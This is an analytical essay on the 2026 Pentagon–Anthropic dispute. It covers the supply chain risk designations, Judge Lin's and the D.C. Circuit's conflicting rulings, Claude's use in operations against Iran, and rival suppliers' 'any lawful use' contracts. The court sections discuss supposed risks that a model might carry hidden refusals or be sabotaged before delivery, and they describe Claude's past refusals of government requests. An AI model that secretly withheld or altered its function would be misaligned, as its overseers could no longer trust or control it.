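### Essential and dangerous at once

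Hegseth made both threats in the same meeting. Rozenshtein found it hard to reconcile compulsion, which would have treated Claude as essential to the military, with designation, which would have treated it as a product that had to be removed from military systems. Lin later counted the threat of compulsion as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

The designation and an order under the act are not strictly contradictory. A buyer who needs a product from a supplier it distrusts might try either to take control of the supply or to get out. This explanation makes sense if the Pentagon was worried about the usage restrictions, since an order under the act might have removed them. It is less convincing if the worry was sabotage, the kind of danger the Pentagon cited for the designation, because a company forced to supply the military would have more reason to tamper with its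 product than a willing one.

A four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March is the government's closest attempt to explain how the Pentagon could reasonably want Claude in the autumn and fear it by March. Michael argued that the risk had grown during the negotiations from a business problem that the Pentagon could perhaps manage to an unacceptable threat. He said Anthropic had insisted on restrictions beyond those in law, claimed a role in approving operations, used the talks for publicity and questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

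The dates make this hard to accept. The government threatened to compel Anthropic only three days before ordering its exclusion. On 4 March, two days after the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government argued in court that these talks showed it was not punishing Anthropic for its public statements. They may, but they also suggest that Michael was ready to keep buying from a company he had just described as hostile.

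The government then told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery, whatever the contract allowed. This made the government's position harder to defend, because Hegseth had told the company to sign or face designation, and signing would not have removed that risk.

### The orders of 27 February

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not accept them "in good conscience". The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that agencies already relying on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution.

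Just over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and prohibiting every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would stop a manufacturer of army boots from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Two courts considered whether these actions were legal and reached different conclusions.

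Lawfare observed that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Even so, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out in its second lawsuit that the Pentagon required the company to keep supplying Claude even while forbidding other contractors to use it.

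Civilian agencies acted within days. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Treasury and the State Department cut ties with the company. On 2 March, three days after the president told agencies to stop using Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to find out what depended on it and look for alternatives.

Fortune (2026) reports that, after the announcements, Anthropic received a formal letter of designation on 4 March, and the Pentagon said the next day that the designation was "effective immediately". That same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. According to The Jerusalem Post, Amodei responded that the two sides had been discussing how to wind down the use of Claude and how Anthropic might still work with the military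 under its safeguards. He also apologised for a leaked memo to staff, which had attributed the Pentagon's dislike of Anthropic partly to the company's failure to give Trump dictator-style praise.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the orders. Two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in the attack and kept using it (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

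Much of this work ran through Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. According to a BBC report of 5 October, reprinted by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage. The data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as finding possible military targets. Officials also often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Some US allies also share intelligence through Maven.

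The Pentagon had no replacement ready. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael later called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any developer can fall behind its competitors.

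The government therefore punished its supplier despite depending on it, contrary to the simple model of a regulator with no alternative. Its dependence affected the timing instead. The six-month phase-out let Hegseth announce the exclusion at once and delay most of the disruption until the Pentagon had other models in place. Most of Anthropic's losses would have begun immediately, because its commercial customers had no such grace period. More than a hundred of them contacted the company about the orders.

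### Government use of Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government became interested in Mythos, a new Anthropic model. On 7 April the company announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials.

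Lin cites news reports from around this time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, were beginning to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute.

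The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible explanation is that Lin had suspended the February orders on 26 March, so civilian agencies were free to use Anthropic's products again. Officials may also have thought it safer to let a model search software for weaknesses than to build it into a system for choosing targets. Neither fits very well with Trump's promise never to do business with the company again.

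Mythos also complicates the idea of switching cost, because a developer that keeps producing better models can become necessary again after it has been replaced. The Pentagon could pay once to replace Claude in Maven, but the government would still have to decide, each time a better model came out, whether it could do without it.

### The end of the phase-out

The Pentagon missed Hegseth's six-month deadline of 27 August. In September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, that the work in Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

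The BBC's sources disagreed about Maven. Several people familiar with the matter, including former officials and contractors, said Claude was still part of the system and the military had used it in operations against Iran as recently as the last week of September. The sources may have been describing different parts of a large system, or Michael may have been too optimistic. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and Michael had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a success.

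On 5 October, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. If the statement is accurate, the removal took a little over seven months, which is more than a month longer than Hegseth had allowed but far less than the 18 months some Pentagon users had predicted. In the week before the statement, Trump had met Amodei twice at the White House and called him "great".

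## The courts on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Much of the difference comes from the wording of two laws that the Pentagon had used against Anthropic on the same day.

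### Two letters and two laws

Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that Anthropic received two letters from the Pentagon on 4 March, both dated 3 March. One relied on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, and the other on section 4713 of Title 41, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

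Congress enacted section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had exposed the military's networks to attack. The defense secretary can use it to keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces. The head of any federal agency can use section 4713, which covers a wider range of information technology. Under both laws an agency can also stop its contractors from using the supplier's products in their work for the agency, but not in their other business.

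The two definitions of "supply chain risk" look almost the same. The quotations below come from Lin's ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and from the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
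| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | None under the statute, but the secretary must explain the decision to Congress | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
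| Court | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition within 60 days |

An adversary who subverts a system is an enemy, or at least acts like one, whereas anyone can manipulate a product, and people do so for good reasons as well as bad.

Only the D.C. Circuit may review an exclusion under section 4713, so Anthropic could not bring all its complaints to one court. It petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 9 March (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The same day, it sued in California over the section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media.

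### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the orders on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. Both sides later asked her for a final decision based on the documents, without a trial.

Anthropic's main claim was that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. To win, it had to show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government answered that the dispute was a contract negotiation and involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed, reasoning that Amodei had argued in an essay, an interview and a public statement about how far governments should use AI, and that people don't lose the right to discuss such a subject by negotiating over it.

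Lin relied largely on the government's own words to assess its motive. In his post, Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons the risk had grown.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, but it did not persuade Lin. The Pentagon had accepted the same two restrictions for two years without recording any supply chain concern, and it first mentioned a designation after the press had covered the dispute. Hegseth also announced the punishment before the formal process had begun, and Lin saw little reason for him to do so unless he wanted to make an example of the company.

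The finding on motive is open to some doubt. Hegseth's ultimatum had been about contract terms, and there is no sign that silence would have satisfied him. Amodei's statement of 26 February was also the company's refusal, so the punishment the next day could have been for speaking publicly or for refusing the terms. Lin's reasoning is stronger for the wider orders, because a disagreement over weapons and surveillance does not explain why the agency that oversees housing finance had to stop using Claude.

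Courts give the government more freedom to respond to the speech of its employees and contractors than to the speech of the general public, because it has to get its work done. Lin held that this extra freedom covers ending or refusing a contract, but not a ban across the whole government or an order to private companies. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more lenient to the government. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop public criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not say yes or no.

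#### Due process

Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by condemning Anthropic before hearing from it. A damaged reputation does not by itself entitle a company to a hearing, so Anthropic also had to show that it had lost a legal right. Lin found that it had lost the right to compete for federal work. Her closest precedent was the D.C. Circuit's ruling for Hesai nine days earlier, on 18 August. The Pentagon had labelled Hesai a Chinese military company, and the court held that the Pentagon should first have disclosed its unclassified evidence and let Hesai reply.

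Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. An earlier exchange of letters might have made a difference, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's belief that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before hearing from the company. But the Pentagon decides when a new Claude model goes onto its systems, so it could have refused new models while it waited for Anthropic's answer.

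#### The definition and the missing alternatives

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract.

The government argued that a supplier that could not get its way might turn to sabotage, and that a judge should defer to the military's prediction. Lin found no support for the prediction except Anthropic's public criticism and one executive's question about an operation. If that were enough, she wrote, the limits in the statute would mean nothing, because the secretary could apply the label to any supplier that seemed arrogant or difficult.

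The secretary must also find that milder measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones the Pentagon considered. Hegseth signed the finding and sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but neither the letters nor anything else in the record discussed an alternative. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, using the help Amodei had offered.

The Pentagon told Lin that this would not have kept Claude out of its contractors' products. The worry was reasonable, since Claude had reached classified networks through Palantir. Lin replied that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts worth more than $45,000 with excluded companies. Those rules might have left a gap, because they exempt off-the-shelf commercial products. But Michael never mentioned the problem in his memorandum, and a court reviewing an official decision mostly looks at the reasons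 officials had when they made it.

The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment from its undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. He explained that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but nobody had changed the regulation. It was a poor arrangement in any case, because Michael was negotiating with Anthropic while he assessed how dangerous it was.

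All but one of the documents supporting the designation dated from 2 or 3 March, after Hegseth had announced the result. The exception, a contractor's background report of 26 February, contained no evidence of the supposed risks. Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext.

#### The ban on contractors' other business

The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors end all commercial activity with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute allowed such an order and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it. Lin concluded that he did mean it. Law firms had advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and Hegseth had never withdrawn the order. The government's lawyer had also declined to accept a court order against it. The Pentagon could have enforced the ban without citing it, by giving its next contract to another company.

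In a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets outsiders advise a court, trade associations told Lin that companies had already ended contracts and frozen partnerships. They feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". In another brief, 38 people who work on AI warned that the orders would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined, also supported Anthropic.

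#### What Lin ordered

Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the orders. She refused the government even a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It also lost part of its case against agencies such as NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, which had taken only interim steps.

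Lin's ruling prevents the Pentagon from treating Anthropic as an enemy, but the Pentagon may still choose whichever AI supplier it likes, move its work to other companies and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, thought she had overlooked what the military needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he agreed that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But he argued that a supplier creates serious uncertainty for commanders if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product they rely on. The D.C. Circuit accepted much the same argument a month later.

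### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao handled the section 4713 case from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. MeriTalk reports that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

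Fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs supported Anthropic, and one, from Thayer, supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former defense secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic theologians. Rozenshtein also filed a brief for the company.

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. Anthropic filed a second petition in response (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026),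 and the court joined it to the first.

#### Why malice did not matter

Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Because the definition begins with sabotage and malicious functions, it said, the closing words "or otherwise manipulate" should cover only similar behaviour. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, rejected this. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he reasoned that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive and that the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason.

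On that reading, the case against Anthropic was easy to make, because the company freely describes how it shapes Claude's behaviour, and Katsas cited its own executives. The company trains Claude to follow a written constitution, a set of principles on matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, and has blocked it from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Katsas concluded that Anthropic deliberately manipulates how a model works by training it to refuse. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling this a "certainty" rather than a risk, and as saying he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

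The majority has a good textual argument. Congress had the older definition when it wrote the 2018 act, and it replaced "an adversary" with "any person". The government also has a practical argument. A missile defence system that does not fire because of its maker's principles fails just as badly as one that an enemy has sabotaged, so a commander has reason to care about the refusal whatever the motive.

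It is unclear where the majority's definition stops, because most software makers deliberately prevent some uses of their products. A program that locks after several wrong passwords, for example, is designed to deny its user a function. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough, so the Pentagon could not ban every program with a password. But these are largely matters of judgement on which courts defer to the secretary, so suppliers have little protection if he uses the power unreasonably. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology industry association whose members sell to the government, criticises the ruling for making contractors' position more uncertain.

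#### Why restrictions inside the model counted

The government no longer argued that Anthropic could alter Claude on the Pentagon's systems. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could supply updated ones. Judge Katsas also relied on Claude's past refusals of government requests.

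The dispute about an overseas operation also counted against Anthropic. Press reports that the company put into the record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Katsas wrote that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. Officials might still have wondered about the next operation despite Amodei's assurance about that one.

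Anthropic said in a filing that Hegseth had fallen back on a fear of hidden limits that the Pentagon's testing might miss. It called the exclusion a designation "in search of a justification", according to Law & Crime. The government had changed its explanation, but that does not make the new fear baseless.

#### Speech and due process

Katsas dismissed the speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. A buyer may generally insist on the terms it needs, even if the seller publicly explains why it refuses them.

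The due process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then given it a fair chance to object. Section 4713 allows the secretary to delay notice when national security urgently requires it, and Hegseth had found that it did. Calling the notice prompt was somewhat generous, since Anthropic (2026), in its brief to the court, wrote that it received the letter on 4 March but the determination itself only on 19 March. It is also hard to see why the Pentagon, which gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, could not have waited a few weeks for a reply, though the best explanation is probably that a long removal has to start early.

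#### Henderson's dissent

Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, thought the majority had given the Pentagon far more power than Congress intended. She wrote that Congress had aimed the 2018 act at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. It had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the ruling, as MeriTalk quotes her, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she thought Anthropic did meet the act's definition, which is hard to reconcile with these passages.)

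She objects partly because the ruling gives the Pentagon a strong position in every future negotiation, even if it never issues another designation.

#### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. The majority would presumably reply that "any person" is also Congress's wording. The case was still open in mid-November, and the exclusion remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

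### Where the rulings conflict

The two courts do not contradict each other on the definitions. Lin decided that Anthropic was not an adversary who might subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit decided that it was a person who might manipulate a product. RedState reports that Katsas drew this distinction. A company can pose no risk under the first law and still pose one under the second, even though both laws use the same name for the danger.

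Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed over milder measures, although both statutes require the same finding and Hegseth made both designations on the same day. Lin saw only a stock phrase with no reasoning behind it, while the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's objection. The judges differed over how much explanation they could demand from a defense secretary, and perhaps also over how dangerous the situation was.

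The courts also disagreed about free speech, although both were applying the First Amendment. This is partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin's case included a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which both look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's own exclusion, which looks more like an ordinary refusal to buy. But Lin also found that the section 3252 designation was itself retaliation, and it is hard to believe that Hegseth wanted to silence Anthropic in one letter and only to protect his systems in the other.

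Lin required notice in advance as a matter of due process, while the D.C. Circuit accepted notice afterwards. Section 4713's exception for urgent cases may partly explain the difference. But Lin, relying on the D.C. Circuit's own decision about Hesai, pointed out that following a statute does not excuse an agency from following the Constitution.

Neither court has to follow the other. The government had appealed Lin's first order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation, the Supreme Court would have more reason to take up the question.

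### What the lawsuits achieved

Lin's temporary order came early enough to have a practical effect. After 26 March other agencies could use Claude again, and contractors could use it in their other business. Anthropic had estimated that the government's orders would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. Those are the company's own figures, from a case in which it had to show harm, but a ban on dealing with any military contractor would clearly have been very expensive.

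The D.C. Circuit issued its decision 200 days after the first petition. By then, the Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude had ended. If Anthropic had won, the Pentagon would have had to cancel an exclusion that had largely achieved its purpose, but it could still have declined to reinstate Claude.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government "only had to win once". Contractors must still keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to look for indirect uses too. Lin's ruling protects the right of a company that writes code for both a bank and the army to keep using Claude for the bank, but the company may find it simpler to use another model for everything.

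The courts provided better accountability, in Bovens's sense, than Congress did. The congressional committees received letters without the explanation the law requires, and did not ask for more. In court, the government had to publish Michael's memorandum and months of emails. On 17 March, Michael repeated under oath his warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next sworn statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Without the lawsuit, officials might have gone on believing the warning.

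Correcting that mistake did not change the Pentagon's decision, because the D.C. Circuit accepted the government's remaining reason. Judges can reject a false explanation, but when they defer to an agency on national security, it may need to give only a plausible one.

The lawsuits also could not restore what Anthropic had invested in the Pentagon as a customer. A court can protect a supplier's right to compete for the next contract, but the officials the supplier sued still decide who wins it.

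## The Pentagon's other AI suppliers and the "any lawful use" term

Other AI companies accepted the terms that Anthropic refused. Each new agreement brought the Pentagon closer to replacing Claude and made it harder for any one developer to insist on usage restrictions, because a competitor was ready to sell without them.

### The January memorandum

Hegseth set the terms for these purchases on 9 January 2026, in a Department of War (2026) memorandum on AI strategy. He wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Hegseth needed no new statute, because a defense secretary can tell his staff which terms to seek, and a later secretary can withdraw the order just as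 easily.

The term replaces the developer's list of forbidden uses with the limits set by law. Defense One (2026) explains that a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, and a court or Congress can disagree only after learning of the use. The Pentagon had not published the term's standard wording when the law blog LexBlog described the memorandum.

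Two of Hegseth's other orders affect how much the Pentagon depends on its suppliers. He told programme managers to insist on modular systems, documented well enough for another company to connect a replacement without the main contractor's help. That should make it easier to switch suppliers. He also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. This narrows the choice of suppliers to companies at the frontier. It also leaves less time for testing, although the Pentagon later told the courts that its tests might miss hidden refusals in a new version of Claude. Hegseth accepted the trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

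*Governance as a "Blocker"* criticises Hegseth for treating security authorisations and testing as obstacles, which a new Barrier Removal Board can waive if no statute requires them. The article also argues that the "any lawful use" term shifts risk management from the developer to the government. The Pentagon would probably agree and point to the military's own procedures. But if the Pentagon is waiving some of those procedures, they are a weaker argument for dropping the developers' restrictions.

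### The agreements with xAI, OpenAI and Google

On 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, a defense official confirmed that Elon Musk's company xAI would let the military use its model Grok in classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude and expected trouble replacing Claude with Grok, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. The agreement's text is not public, so it is unclear whether xAI kept any limits or safeguards of its own.

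OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published parts of it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not accept: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's restrictions. The contract itself allows "all lawful purposes", and most of the limits it adds refer to the law or to the Pentagon's own rules.

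OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon says the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control in some situation, this sentence does not require it either. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at the time, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but it cites the directive for its testing requirements. The sentence on human control has no date, so OpenAI's reading may depend on unpublished parts of the contract.

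The original text on surveillance prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to leave room for constrained monitoring. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. This addresses much of Amodei's worry about records agencies hold lawfully, but it would not clearly cover surveillance that results unintentionally from other work. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

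OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as the contract. It runs the model in the cloud, alongside programs called classifiers that detect forbidden uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances monitor the work. The company keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms. It argues that the model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a copy on the device. This is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud.

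These safeguards let OpenAI check for forbidden uses and update its classifiers while the military is using the model, which Anthropic cannot do. The D.C. Circuit was concerned that Anthropic could enforce its limits through the model, but OpenAI seems at least as able to do so. The Pentagon's best answer is that OpenAI is less likely to block a lawful operation because it agreed that the law sets the limits. If that was its reasoning, the Pentagon cared more about who had the authority to set limits than about whether a supplier could enforce them. OpenAI opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

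Google followed on 27 April by amending an existing contract to make its Gemini models available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reports. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from the news site The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites The Information's report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Google has therefore apparently given up some of the technical control that OpenAI kept. It also has no veto over how the Pentagon uses Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026).

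Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the agreement. A similar protest in 2018 led Google to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, but this time management went ahead (Fortune, 2026). However, Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. A company can avoid working on a particular weapon by not bidding for it, but that gives it no control over how the military uses a general model it has already sold.

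On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reports that officials did not give the contracts' value or the timing, or say which models would come first.

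### GenAI.mil

For unclassified work, Pentagon staff can use commercial AI models through GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use it. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that the platform had over a million users within two months. By September, more than two million people had used it in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

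Some official claims about GenAI.mil are hard to believe. In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). But that month the Department of War (2026) put the number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil at just over 1.6 million. Those users had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in about six months, which comes to at most 60 or so each, so many of them were probably occasional users.

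The Pentagon also says the platform has hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox. The official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems.

Even for unclassified work, the Pentagon took nearly seven months after announcing a second supplier to make it available. It announced on 9 February that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but staff could not use it until 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. Grok became available on the same day. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that both had to meet Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security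 standard for sensitive unclassified data. Updating a model that the Pentagon has already approved may be quicker, but Hegseth's 30-day target looks ambitious.

### Whether more suppliers mean less dependence

The eight companies in the May announcement differ as sources of frontier models. Of the eight, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have models on GenAI.mil. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle are major cloud providers, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Reflection is a newer company that Nvidia backs, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

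The Pentagon is still in a much better position with three developers than with one. Having several addresses Michael's worry that a sole supplier might fall behind, and it also helps if one developer raises its prices, adds restrictions or goes bankrupt. It helps much less with a failure in something that all the models share, such as a cloud provider, a security approval or the platform staff use to access them.

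Suppose, in made-up numbers, that each model has a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the platform they share has a 2 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that the Pentagon has no working model at some point is roughly

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05ⁿ

where n is the number of models (this treats any failures in the same year as overlapping). With one model the chance is 6.9 per cent, and with two it falls to about 2.2 per cent. A third model brings it down only to 2.0 per cent, and no number of further models can bring it below that. After the second model, the Pentagon would gain more from a second platform.

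Something similar applies to Palantir's Maven. The Pentagon now depends less on any one model because Palantir can swap one for another, but that doesn't make Palantir itself easier to replace. Hegseth's order on modular systems could help if programme managers enforce it against the main contractors as well as the AI developers.

### SpaceX

SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026 and so now supplies Grok. It also launches many of the military's satellites, provides the military with satellite communications and carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station.

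In June 2025, after Elon Musk fell out with Trump over a budget bill, Trump suggested saving billions of dollars by ending Musk's government contracts and subsidies. Musk responded that his company SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking crews to the International Space Station, but he took this back within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that it could not cancel most of them because the Pentagon and NASA needed the work. That same month, the Pentagon gave Musk's AI company, xAI, an AI agreement worth up to $200 million.

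Trump's threat failed because nobody else could have replaced most of what SpaceX did at short notice, as in the simple model of a regulator without an alternative. Musk's threat was not very believable either, because SpaceX would have lost a major customer. Anthropic was much easier to punish because it sold the Pentagon one kind of product and had competitors who wanted the business. Two cases don't prove a rule, and personal relations with Trump probably mattered in both. But a company that supplies several things the government can't replace is better protected than a company with one replaceable product.

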